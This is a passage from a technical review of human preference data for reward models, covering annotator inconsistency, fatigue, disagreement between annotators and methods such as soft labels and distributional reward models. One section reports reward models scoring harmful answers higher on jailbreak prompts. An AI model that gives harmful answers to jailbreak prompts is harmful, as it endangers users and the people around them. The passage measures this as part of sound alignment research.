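The team converted the prompts into vectors and looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. For PRISM, they required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. For PluriHarms, they used a threshold of 0.7 because annotators never saw the same prompt twice. They counted two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by 15 points or more, which is roughly one standard deviation of the differences within a single annotator's ratings.

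By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own similar pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

All of these figures probably overstate instability. A PRISM score is a judgment of the response, and the responses differed in 71 of the 136 inconsistent pairs. The 56% figure appears to come from a much larger pool in the paper's appendix, where 55% of 43,933 pairs of similar prompts had scores at least 15 points apart. That rate hardly changes when the similarity threshold is raised from 0.6 to 1.0. If people had been judging the same thing repeatedly, more similar prompts should have produced smaller differences in scores. It is more likely that people were rightly giving different scores to different responses.

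The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. It covers only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by 90 to 100 people. The team judged that four of the seven pairs differ in substance. In one, the second prompt asks for a more graphic account of cruelty to a cat. On the three pairs the team considered equivalent, 29% of annotators' ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

Those three pairs are a test for framing effects, in which a change of wording changes the answer although the question is the same. The classic example is that people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate. Two of the PluriHarms pairs produced large swings, but of different kinds:

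| Equivalent prompts about | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording | Annotators who moved more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives' education | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding flaws in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

In the app pair, many people changed their ratings, but about as much in one direction as in the other, so the errors cancel out and a reward model would learn little from them. In the reactor pair, the first wording got higher ratings on average, and one person's rating went from 100 to 0. A reward model could learn to react to particular words from this kind of change. The wording may not be the only cause, though, because the first prompt asks for a rapid rise in reactivity and the second for maximum power, and a reader could take these as different aims.

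### Four explanations for a changed rating

To rule out differences in content, the team kept only the PRISM pairs with the same prompt, response and model. In the 44 remaining cases, the same person's scores for an identical exchange differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. The team sorted these cases into four types.

| Type | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
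| Non-attitude: the person has no real preference but answers anyway | 25 | "Hello", answered with a friendly greeting | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference: the person forms a view on the spot | 14 | A noncommittal answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact: the person misreads the task or the response | 4 | A response that only repeats the prompt | 47, 1 |
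| Genuine preference that has not settled | 1 | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection | 63, 85 |

The idea of non-attitudes comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people asked the same political questions months apart often gave nearly random answers. The idea of constructed preferences comes from psychology. Someone judging the Kanye West answer may think of balance one day and evasiveness another, and both are fair ways to judge it.

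The types need different remedies. Non-attitudes carry no information, so developers should leave them out or give them less weight. A constructed preference still carries some information. An annotator who picks A in three contexts out of four has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley-Terry model can represent as a margin of $\ln 3$, about 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reading, provided the changes come from weighing real considerations and not from wording or the order of the responses. Artifacts call for clearer instructions or a different annotator.

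However, the sorting rests on interpretation. As evidence for its scheme, the team reports that all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were non-attitudes. But generic content was one of the features it used to identify non-attitudes, so this result was close to guaranteed. A score entered by mistake would also look like a non-attitude. The matching covered the prompt, response and model but not the earlier conversation, so "You're welcome! I'm happy I could provide some useful tips" might deserve one score after good advice and another after bad advice.

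The 44 cases also can't show how common instability is, because the team selected them for having large differences. They don't show how people choose between two responses either. Someone might score a greeting at 50 on Monday and 100 on Friday, yet prefer it to an insult on both days. Ratings and choices can also conflict. In a 1971 experiment, people chose one option over another but gave the rejected one the higher rating. So the PRISM results are a reason to run test-retests on preference pairs, but they can't replace those tests.

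### What happens when inconsistent annotators are left out

The best-known number in the paper is that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. For this analysis the team used another measure of inconsistency. They assigned the prompts to themes such as child harm or privacy and calculated, for each annotator $a$ and theme $t$,

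$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within theme } t}{\text{expected variance of } a\text{'s ratings in random groups of the same size}}$$

A value near 1 means the annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as they would in a random set of prompts. The more consistent annotators, those below the median on this measure, gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than those above it. The correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. The team concludes that unstable annotators are systematically more permissive, so their errors don't cancel out.

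Some of the correlation between consistency and higher average scores may instead come from annotators who condemn whole topics. An annotator who gives every prompt about child harm a score of 100 has no variance within that theme and counts as perfectly consistent. One who scores the mild prompts lower than the serious ones counts as less consistent and has a lower average. The measure therefore can't separate unstable judgment from careful distinctions within a theme.

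To test how this affects labels, the team repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote, counting ratings above 50 as harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the label for 17 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. Together these make up just under 19% of the prompts, so the 18.6% figure seems to add both comparisons. Removing the less consistent annotators seems to have changed about 11% of the labels.

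The team did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings and left open whether filtering would improve one. They also tested whether age, education, politics, psychological traits and other characteristics could predict who would be inconsistent. These explained almost nothing, so screening people by background before hiring them would not help.

### Signs of fatigue and inattention

Annotators might change their answers simply because they get tired or stop reading. Ghafouri and colleagues counter that the inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks, but such checks miss a lot of guessing. An annotator who guesses on one pair in five will fail a check with two possible answers only 10% of the time, and has a 35% chance of passing ten in a row.

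Researchers check annotators' consistency and attention in several ways. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark built from preferences about advertisements in chatbot responses, includes a question with a verifiable answer. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) included pairs of identical responses, and in the second round annotators gave 15 of 16 of these pairs the top score for similarity. Annotators also rated some ordinary pairs again with the order of the responses reversed, and their ratings were highly stable. Those ratings measured how alike two responses were, which may be easier to judge consistently than which one is better.

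Time per item is the easiest signal to collect but among the hardest to interpret. People speed up as they learn a task. In *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018), the time spent on each tweet fell over roughly the first 25 tweets, well before fatigue was a likely cause. In *Assessing the difficulty of annotating medical data in crowdworking* (Rother, Niemann and colleagues, 2021), 29 students decided whether a patient's record looked more like that of a healthy person or of someone with fatty liver disease. Across 30 such comparisons, correctness had no overall correlation with the time taken, the students' stated certainty or the electrical activity of their skin, a sign of stress. Correlations appeared only when the researchers accounted for which comparison the students were judging. A single minimum time for all items would therefore be a crude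 way to filter answers.

Long runs of the same label can show that someone is clicking without reading. If the interface assigns the better response to the left or right at random, an attentive annotator's choices of side should look like coin tosses, with an average run of two. The chance that any ten given choices all fall on the same side is 1 in 512. In tasks with fixed categories, the expected run depends on how common each label is. If a share $s_k$ of the items has label $k$ and the order is random, the average run is

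$$\frac{1}{1 - \sum_k s_k^2}$$

An annotator who labels mostly neutral texts will produce long runs without being tired.

Researchers can also compare labels from early and late in a session. This works only if the items come in random order, since otherwise the later ones may be harder.

### Whether labels get worse over time

The clearest decline was in sentiment labeling. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three native Setswana speakers label 3,565 tweets. Their chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh, and two of the three produced steadily longer runs of identical labels. The annotators also got faster, from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, but mostly before agreement dropped. They had spent no less time on the tweets they disagreed about than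 on the others.

The longer runs of identical labels are modest evidence of fatigue. The average run rose from 1.4–1.5 labels to 1.7–1.9, while drawing labels at random from the corpus's overall mix would give about 1.6.

The time between the three annotators' labels was a stronger predictor of agreement. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labeled a tweet within a minute, and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The team attributes this to shared energy levels and shared interpretations of borderline cases. But all three labeled the same tweet within a minute 901 times, so they may well have been sitting together and discussing their answers, which would also produce near-perfect agreement. In that case, agreement may have dropped in later batches partly because the students had stopped working at the same time. The later batches also coincided with tests and deadlines at their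 university.

Elsewhere, label quality stayed the same or improved. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to identify techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in dialogues written by a language model. Each person labeled 30 texts in the first week, about 175 others over the next two weeks, and then the first 30 again. Their self-agreement on the repeated texts was only 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, though higher than the 0.32 to 0.33 between different people. They worked faster the second time, taking 5.9 minutes per text instead of 6.6, and felt more confident.

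The second set of labels was also slightly more useful. Given 30 labeled texts as examples, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.536 at matching the annotators' labels on the other texts when the examples had the later labels, and 0.521 when they had the earlier ones. The later labels may have done better because they followed the same conventions as the test labels, not because they reflected better judgment. The organizers held a session to clear up misunderstandings after the first 30 texts, and both the later labels and the test labels were made after it.

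Still, some of the changed answers in the experiment may have been corrections, so they can't all be counted as errors. As the annotators grew tired, their reported workload rose from 51 to 61 points on a standard questionnaire, with more effort and frustration, but their labels got no worse by any measure the team used.

None of this involved preferences between responses, and direct measurements of fatigue in that task are scarce. The closest is a check in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026). Seven students each compared 60 pairs of short stories over seven days, answering six questions about each pair. All kept a steady pace. Three reported fatigue afterwards. One of them thought it would have changed their answers, and the other two said "maybe".

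One of the seven annotators took a median of 108 seconds per pair of stories, which would require reading more than 550 words a minute even with no time spent answering. The researchers kept this annotator's answers, partly because the annotator was a professional reader and partly because removing the answers changed the results by at most 1.9 points. The second reason is weak. The group preferred the stories by reasoning models 55% of the time, so removing even an annotator who had chosen at random would have changed that figure by less than one point.

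The seven annotators agreed on which story they preferred only 52% of the time, barely more than chance. The researchers attribute this to real differences in taste, since most annotators' overall choices matched their own answers on at least one specific quality, such as engagement. But annotators gave both answers on the same page at the same time, so the match shows that they had a reason for their choice but doesn't show that they would have made the same choice a week later.

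### When everyone is tired in the same way

If annotators' lapses are independent, pooling many labels removes most of their effect. *LLMAdBench* repeatedly split its annotations into random halves and estimated people's preferences about ad placement from each half. The estimates agreed with a reliability of about 0.97, which can happen even if each annotator is quite unstable.

This test would not reveal a change that affected all annotators alike, because both halves would contain it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* describes this possibility. If a share $f$ of the labels comes from people under strain, and strain raises their probability of preferring a certain kind of response by $\delta$, the pooled preference shifts by $f\delta$ however many labels there are. With 20% of the labels affected and a shift of 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47 and the fitted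 reward margin moves from 0 to 0.12. This change is tiny for one pair, but it would recur in every pair of the same kind.

Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and answers within each group have a correlation of 0.1, the workforce provides only as much information as 48 independent people.

The paper hypothesizes that annotators who spend long periods on distressing material come to prefer responses that validate the user immediately and without conditions. All of its numbers are illustrative. The evidence that such work causes strain comes mainly from content moderation, and little of it concerns people who rank responses. Public preference datasets usually lack the records needed to test the hypothesis, such as how long each annotator had been working, when they took breaks and what they had read before.

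### Breaks, caps and repeated items

Limiting session length is a plausible idea, but it has little direct evidence behind it. *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024) reports signs of fatigue after about an hour of labeling conversations, which suggests roughly where a cap might go. Participants who used a tool designed for the task reported a lower mental load. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend that annotators finish each batch within a set period and that organizers watch for lengthening runs. But neither team compared labels made with and without a break or a cap, so we don't know how breaks or caps affect preference data.

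Repeated items are more clearly useful for measuring how unstable an annotator's answers are. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing annotators 5% to 8% of their items twice, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, five annotators each label 2,000 items at 50 cents an item, so repeating 5% adds $250 to the $5,000 cost.

Twenty repeats are too few to judge an individual annotator. Someone who would repeat 70% of their choices in the long run could easily score anywhere from 50%, the score expected from random choices, to 90% on 20 pairs. In the $5,000 example, each person gets 100 repeats, which narrows the range to about 9 points either way, or about 4 points for all five annotators together. Small numbers of repeats are therefore better for estimating the stability of a whole batch than for deciding whom to dismiss or how much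 weight to give each annotator in the loss. If people remember their first answers, the estimate will be too high.

Repeats can also show which judgments to trust, as when *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only clear preferences. They could directly test whether fatigue lowers quality, too. Annotators would judge some pairs early in one session and late in another, in random order, and then a third time when rested. If quality drops during a session, the late answers would match the rested ones less often than the early answers do.

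## When annotators disagree with each other

Repeating a comparison shows how often one person's answers change, but much of the disagreement in preference data is between people. Most public datasets don't show this disagreement, because they contain one label per pair or combine several labels into one before release. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual labels behind two datasets and published them with the support of the datasets' creators.

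For MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. They could call the pair a tie or say that one response was slightly or significantly better. For HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and the team treated the response with the higher score as the preferred one.

Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, unless all of them had only slight preferences. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. Their weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more heavily than small ones, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

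These shares don't show why people disagreed. Suppose everyone has the same taste, but each annotator independently picks the more popular response 84% of the time, which would produce the agreement rate seen among InstructGPT's contractors. With four annotators per pair, at least one would then dissent on half of all pairs. The share of pairs with any disagreement also grows with the number of annotators, which may partly explain why it is higher for MultiPref.

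### What people disagree about

To find the causes of disagreement, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories. Three of the researchers then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset, and their agreement had a kappa of just under 0.6. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
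| Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Underspecified prompt | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one response describes the server and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings to compare two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
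| Complexity | A more or less technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | Rejecting or answering a question about physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | Declining or attempting a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways to reject the premise of a question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
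| Errors in the responses | Two wrong algorithms for the same mathematical task | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste, with complexity, verbosity or an underspecified prompt contributing to over 75% of cases. However, they inferred this from reading the pairs and didn't ask the annotators. When one response is seven times as long as the other, length is an obvious possible explanation, but the dissenter may have had another reason or clicked carelessly. The frequencies come from at most 150 pairs per dataset, so a figure of 38% could easily be off by 8 percentage points.

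### Taste, noise and forced choices

The labels in most datasets aren't enough to answer the question. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that three quite different situations produce the same anonymous votes. The table shows all three for a pair with evenly split votes.

| What is going on | Two people disagree | One person changes their answer | People abstain if allowed |
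|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's choice varies at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always choose A, half always choose B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, but the form requires one | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Anonymous forced choices reveal only the first of these percentages. Showing people the same pair twice adds the second, and letting them abstain adds the third. The difference between the first and second percentages measures lasting disagreement, as in the self-agreement formula above. The team confirmed this only in simulations, where the main experiment used 512 anonymous labels per question. Real datasets have a handful of labels per pair, so developers could at best estimate lasting disagreement for a whole category of pairs, such as those that differ mainly in length.

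Forcing annotators to choose between two acceptable responses can create disagreement. *Hidden Consensus* gives the example of Malaysia's independence, which could be dated to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. In its study, 20 Malaysians marked responses as acceptable or not instead of choosing between them. Three people judged three responses to each of 107 prompts, and a majority accepted more than one response for 79% of the prompts.

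People accepted 65% of the responses overall. Independent random ratings at that rate would produce about 80%, so the 79% shows that the participants were easy to satisfy. The paper's argument that they accepted different responses for distinct cultural reasons has to rely on their written explanations.

The choice of annotators may also affect the labels. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each MultiPref pair. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) found that the two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of pairs. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the 2,885 pairs where the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers.

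Chance could account for most of those reversals. If all four people came from one population and each picked the more popular response 84% of the time, the two groups would still prefer opposite responses on about 7% of such pairs. Three language models used as judges all agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. This is better evidence of a real difference, but noisier labels from the experts would produce the same gap.

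### One majority label or every vote

Suppose that three of four annotators prefer response A to response B. If developers train on all four labels, the loss at a margin $m$ is

$$L(m) = -3\ln\sigma(m) - \ln\sigma(-m)$$

If three of four annotators prefer response A to B and the training data keeps all four labels, the loss is lowest when $\sigma(m) = 3/4$, where the margin $m$ is A's score minus B's. This gives $m = \ln 3 \approx 1.1$. With only the majority label, no finite margin minimizes the loss, as with any single label. At a margin of 1.1, the gradient still has size 0.25 and pushes the scores further apart, as it would if all four annotators had chosen A, because the majority label is the same in both cases.

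Training on every vote should therefore give the reward model smaller margins on pairs that divide annotators. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3-8B both ways and comparing the models on new pairs. The table shows the average probability each model assigned to the response it scored higher.

| New pairs | MultiPref, majority label | MultiPref, every vote | HelpSteer2, majority label | HelpSteer2, every vote |
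|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agree | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Most annotators call a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Annotators diverge | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Strong preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

Training on every vote made the models less confident on all pairs. On MultiPref, they were still almost exactly as confident on pairs where annotators disagreed as on pairs where they agreed, and on HelpSteer2 the difference was only a few points.

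This doesn't contradict the calculation, which gives the best margin for a pair in the training data. For a new pair, the model has to predict from the text whether people will disagree. A plausible reason it fails is that the reward model has learned which style most annotators favor, so a large difference in length or format can produce a large margin while also dividing people.

Labels from language models also hide these disagreements. With a standard judging prompt, the judge picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs that annotators disagreed on and 73% of the pairs they agreed on. In HelpSteer2, it picked a winner in 57% of the pairs with disagreement and 65% of the pairs with agreement.

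#### Soft labels

A soft label records the share of votes for each response, so a three-to-one split becomes a target of 0.75 instead of 1. The loss is the average over the four votes, so the best margin is still $\ln 3$. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) shows that training on soft labels and training on randomly drawn individual votes have the same expected objective. In its experiments with image labels, individual votes worked better than soft labels when each image had only a few votes, and equally well when the full distribution was available. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with preference pairs.

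Four votes give only a rough estimate of the true split. If 60% of people prefer A, four randomly chosen annotators will give A a majority 48% of the time, tie 35% of the time and give B a majority 18% of the time. Soft labels preserve how the votes split but don't reduce this sampling error.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared soft and majority labels on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. On MultiPref, majority labels scored higher on RewardBench (75.9% against 71.7%), but soft labels scored higher on PPE-P, a test based on human preferences (59.3% against 57.1%).

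Soft labels had a larger advantage on PPE-P in the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. The model trained on soft labels scored 0.236, and the one trained on majority labels scored 0.295. The majority-trained model was so overconfident that it did worse than always predicting 50%, which would score 0.25.

### What pooling does when groups want different things

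A divided vote also doesn't show how much the outcome matters to each side. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that helps high school students apply to college. Its developers ask customers whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and would rather read something else.

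Suppose these customers make up 80% of the total. The best-fitting margin for mentioning the grant is then $\ln(0.2/0.8) = -1.39$. But if mentioning it makes the response 10 points better for a low-income student and 1 point worse for everyone else, the average gain is $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$ points, so the reward model would penalize the response that does more good.

The paper uses "hidden context" to mean any information that affects the labels but doesn't reach the reward model, such as the customer's income in this example. It proves that no method using only comparisons can recover the average benefit in every case with hidden context.

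#### The Borda count

With more than two responses, the reward model may not follow the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if annotators compare all pairs of responses equally often and there is enough data, Bradley-Terry training ranks the responses by their Borda count. A response's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another response, averaged over all the alternatives.

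Sixty people in 100 preferred the short one of the two correct answers about South Africa's president to the careful one. Suppose there is also a padded answer that everyone likes less than the careful one. The 60 rank the answers short, careful, padded, and the other 40 rank them careful, padded, short.

| Answer | Preferred to short | Preferred to careful | Preferred to padded | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
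| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Careful | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Padded | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The careful answer now gets the highest reward, although most people prefer the short one. Its fitted score is about 0.31 above the short answer's, which implies that 58% of people prefer it, when only 40% do. As *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes, the Borda count can pass over an option that beats every other one head-to-head. (Sometimes no such option exists, because majority preferences can form a cycle.)

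Nobody ranks the careful answer last, so many people would consider it a reasonable compromise. But it won because of a third answer that nobody ranked first, which is more troubling. The reward for a response therefore depends partly on which other responses the developers chose to include.

Annotators can also get the result they want under this rule by lying. If the 60 people who like the short answer claimed to prefer the padded answer to the careful one, the careful answer's average would fall to 40% and the short one would win. Paid annotators have little reason to do this, but a company voting on its own model's responses on a public site might do it.

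Pooling annotators' labels is much safer when their disagreement is noise. The paper proves that the learned ranking matches the ranking by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. Careless errors might roughly meet this condition, but disagreement between two camps with opposite tastes doesn't.

#### Two sets of instructions in one dataset

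Hidden context can also come from the instructions. In HH-RLHF, annotators chose the more helpful response for half of the comparisons and the more harmless one for the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer.

| Training data | Scores the harmful answer higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
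|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both halves | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model learned a compromise between the two instructions, and on a quarter of the jailbreak prompts that compromise favored the harmful answer. Here the developers could have recorded which instruction applied to each pair.

### Giving each response a range of scores

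When developers don't know the hidden context, they can at least try to detect its effects. Siththaranjan and colleagues have the reward model predict a distribution of scores for each response. In one version this is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, so the probability of preferring A to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

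where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose A's mean is 1 point higher than B's. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that 92% of people will prefer A. If A divides opinion and has a standard deviation of 2, the figure drops to 69%, although its average advantage is the same.

The team measured the share of total variation in scores that came from differences between the responses' mean scores. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF and 0.77 for the harmlessness half, but only 0.53 for the combined data. The lower share showed that something was missing from the combined data, even though the model had not been told about the two sets of instructions.

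The spread can also be used to make the reward more cautious. A second version of the model predicts a probability for each of several possible scores. On the combined data, it scored harmful answers higher on 32.1% of the jailbreak prompts, more often than the ordinary model did. Penalizing responses with a wide spread cut that rate to 13.4% without reducing accuracy on helpfulness.

#### Learning from individual votes

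Zhang and colleagues adapted the normal model to datasets with several labels per pair. Their model predicts how the votes divide among ties, slight preferences and strong preferences, rather than only which response wins. A score difference below 0.5 counts as a tie, and one of 1.5 or more counts as a strong preference. During training, the model also accounts for people's tendency to give similar responses similar scores.

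They used AUROC to measure how well each model recognized divided pairs. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen divided pair gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so guessing gives 0.5. For ordinary reward models, they treated a small margin as a sign of disagreement.

| Reward model | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 | Accuracy, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 |
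|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority label | 0.458 | 0.482 | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| Bradley-Terry, every vote | 0.438 | 0.489 | 64.8% | 67.8% |
| Siththaranjan's normal model | 0.549 | 0.573 | 53.3% | 57.4% |
| Zhang's normal model | 0.615 | 0.582 | 66.4% | 68.4% |
| Zhang's model of 1–5 scores | – | 0.648 | – | 65.9% |

The best result on each dataset is about 0.16 above the majority-label model, and on MultiPref accuracy does not drop. An AUROC of 0.615 is still low, so a developer who used this model to decide which pairs needed more annotators would often pick the wrong ones.

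The comparison also makes the ordinary models look worse than they are. All of them scored below 0.5, which means large margins were a better sign of disagreement than small ones. Nemotron, a publicly available reward model with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.400 on MultiPref. Reversing its signal would give 0.600, almost as good as the new model, though a developer would need some pairs with several labels to discover that the signal should be reversed. These low scores fit the idea that obvious differences in style produce both large margins and disagreement.

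#### Anchors for the scale

Pairwise choices can't determine the scale of these distributions, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the predicted probabilities the same. Fang and colleagues fix the scale with anchors, which are labels that show whether a response exceeds a low quality threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. Together, the two labels sort responses into bad, normal and good.

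Two thresholds are enough because the distribution has two unknowns, its mean and its standard deviation. Suppose the thresholds are at −1 and 1, and a response has an 84% chance of exceeding the first and a 50% chance of exceeding the second. Then the mean is 1, and the lower threshold is one standard deviation below it, so the standard deviation is 2.

Doubling every mean and standard deviation would be harmless by itself, just like adding 5 to every Bradley-Terry score. The problem was that the means and standard deviations learned from pairs alone were strongly correlated, so the standard deviations added little information beyond the means. Anchors weakened that correlation.

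Anchors also raised accuracy on RewardBench. The model trained on MultiPref with anchors from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 80.4%, compared with 73.2% for the normal model without anchors and 71.7% for Bradley-Terry with soft labels. On PPE-P, however, it scored 58.2%, slightly below Bradley-Terry's 59.3%.

The anchor labels came from a strong external reward model or from language models, so they contain information that the other methods never received. The gain could therefore come mostly from copying a better judge. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary reward model trained on the same labels, which would be needed to rule this out. A judge's quality score also doesn't directly measure how much people disagree.

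Fang and colleagues then trained a small policy with each reward model and scored its responses with a separate reward model, UltraRM-13B. The policies trained with anchored models scored well throughout, while the scores of those trained with majority labels or the normal model without anchors soon fell. Because UltraRM also gives each response a single score, this test can't show whether people with minority tastes were better served.

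### Training several reward models

Developers can use a spread of scores to detect that people disagree, but a single policy still has to produce one answer. Another approach is to train several reward models and a separate policy for each.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) represents disagreement among annotators without knowing who gave which label. The method builds a set of weighted reward models so that the total weight of the models favoring a response matches the share of annotators who prefer it. If 60% of annotators prefer a short answer and 40% prefer a careful one, a model with weight 0.6 would favor the short answer and another with weight 0.4 would favor the careful one. Finding a perfect match for many responses is computationally intractable in general, so the method adds one model at a time and trains each on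 the errors that remain.

A developer can then show users answers from several policies, let them choose a policy, or pick one at random according to the weights. The resulting vote shares were more accurate than those of the best possible single ranking, but that is a weak baseline because a single ranking always predicts a unanimous vote. An ordinary reward model can predict a 60% vote with a margin of 0.41. The main advantage of using several reward models is that each is consistent enough to train its own policy.

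A set of reward models that fits annotators' votes doesn't necessarily correspond to real groups of people. If 60% of annotators prefer short answers and 60% prefer formal ones, anywhere from 20% to 60% could want both. The vote shares don't determine the exact figure, so infinitely many sets of reward models can fit the same data.

Developers who know which group each annotator belongs to can train a separate reward model for each group, such as high-income and low-income students. Liu and colleagues describe a less drastic option, which is to model each annotator's reliability using recorded traits such as demographics. Halpern and colleagues object that such traits explain only part of the disagreement and that small groups may supply too little data. Clustering people by their past choices requires no demographic labels, but it assumes that their preferences carry over from one context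 to another.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) concludes that if there can be only one policy, it should maximize the average of people's rewards. The paper also finds that this requires information about the annotators, which fits the Pell Grant example, where vote totals alone gave the wrong answer.

### Disagreement that is plain error

Developers need not preserve every dissenting vote. If three annotators choose the correct sum and one chooses the wrong one, training on all four labels teaches the reward model to give the wrong sum a 25% chance of being preferred. Zhang and colleagues found that errors in the responses contributed to 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Some annotators probably missed the errors, while others may have noticed them and considered them unimportant.

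*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) separates errors from disagreement by adding a label of good, normal or bad to each response. If the chosen response is labeled "normal" and the rejected one "good", the labels contradict the choice, so the method drops the pair as an error. It keeps the disagreement when annotators agree on the winner but not on how much better it is, for example when one labels the pair "good" and "normal" and another labels it "good" and "bad".

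The reward model then predicts a probability for each of several ordered ratings. Suppose the chosen response has a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 5, while the rejected one is equally likely to get a 6 or a 3. The chosen response gets the higher rating with probability $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. Unlike a normal distribution, the predicted distribution can have two peaks, for example when some people love a response and others dislike it.

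The method found contradictions between quality labels and preferences in fewer than 0.1% of pairs. Annotators often disagree about which response is better, so such a low rate suggests that the labels and preferences weren't independent, or that the data had already been cleaned. The method also can't detect a wrong choice between two responses with the same quality label.

More seriously, this definition of disagreement leaves out the cases that Zhang and colleagues studied, in which annotators prefer different responses. If a judge labels the long necklace answer "good" and the short one "normal", this rule treats a sincere preference for the short one as an error. The distinction works well for a wrong sum, which the researchers checked against the correct answer and labeled "bad", but on matters of taste it replaces the annotator's opinion with the judge's.

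### What each method needs from the data

| Method | Labels per pair | Annotator or group identity | Other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label, soft labels or every vote | Several | No | None |
| Siththaranjan's score distributions | One | No | None |
| Zhang's normal model | Several | No | Ties and strength of preference |
| Zhang's model of 1–5 scores | Several | No | A score for each response from each annotator |
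| Normal model with anchors | Several | No | Bad, normal or good labels for some responses |
| Halpern's set of reward models | Several | No | None |
| A reward model for each group | One | Yes | Enough pairs from every group |
| Ordinal ratings with an error check | One | No | Bad, normal or good labels for both responses in each checked pair |
| Separating lasting disagreement from noise | Several, with repeats from the same person | Yes, to match the repeats | An option to abstain, to find people with no preference |

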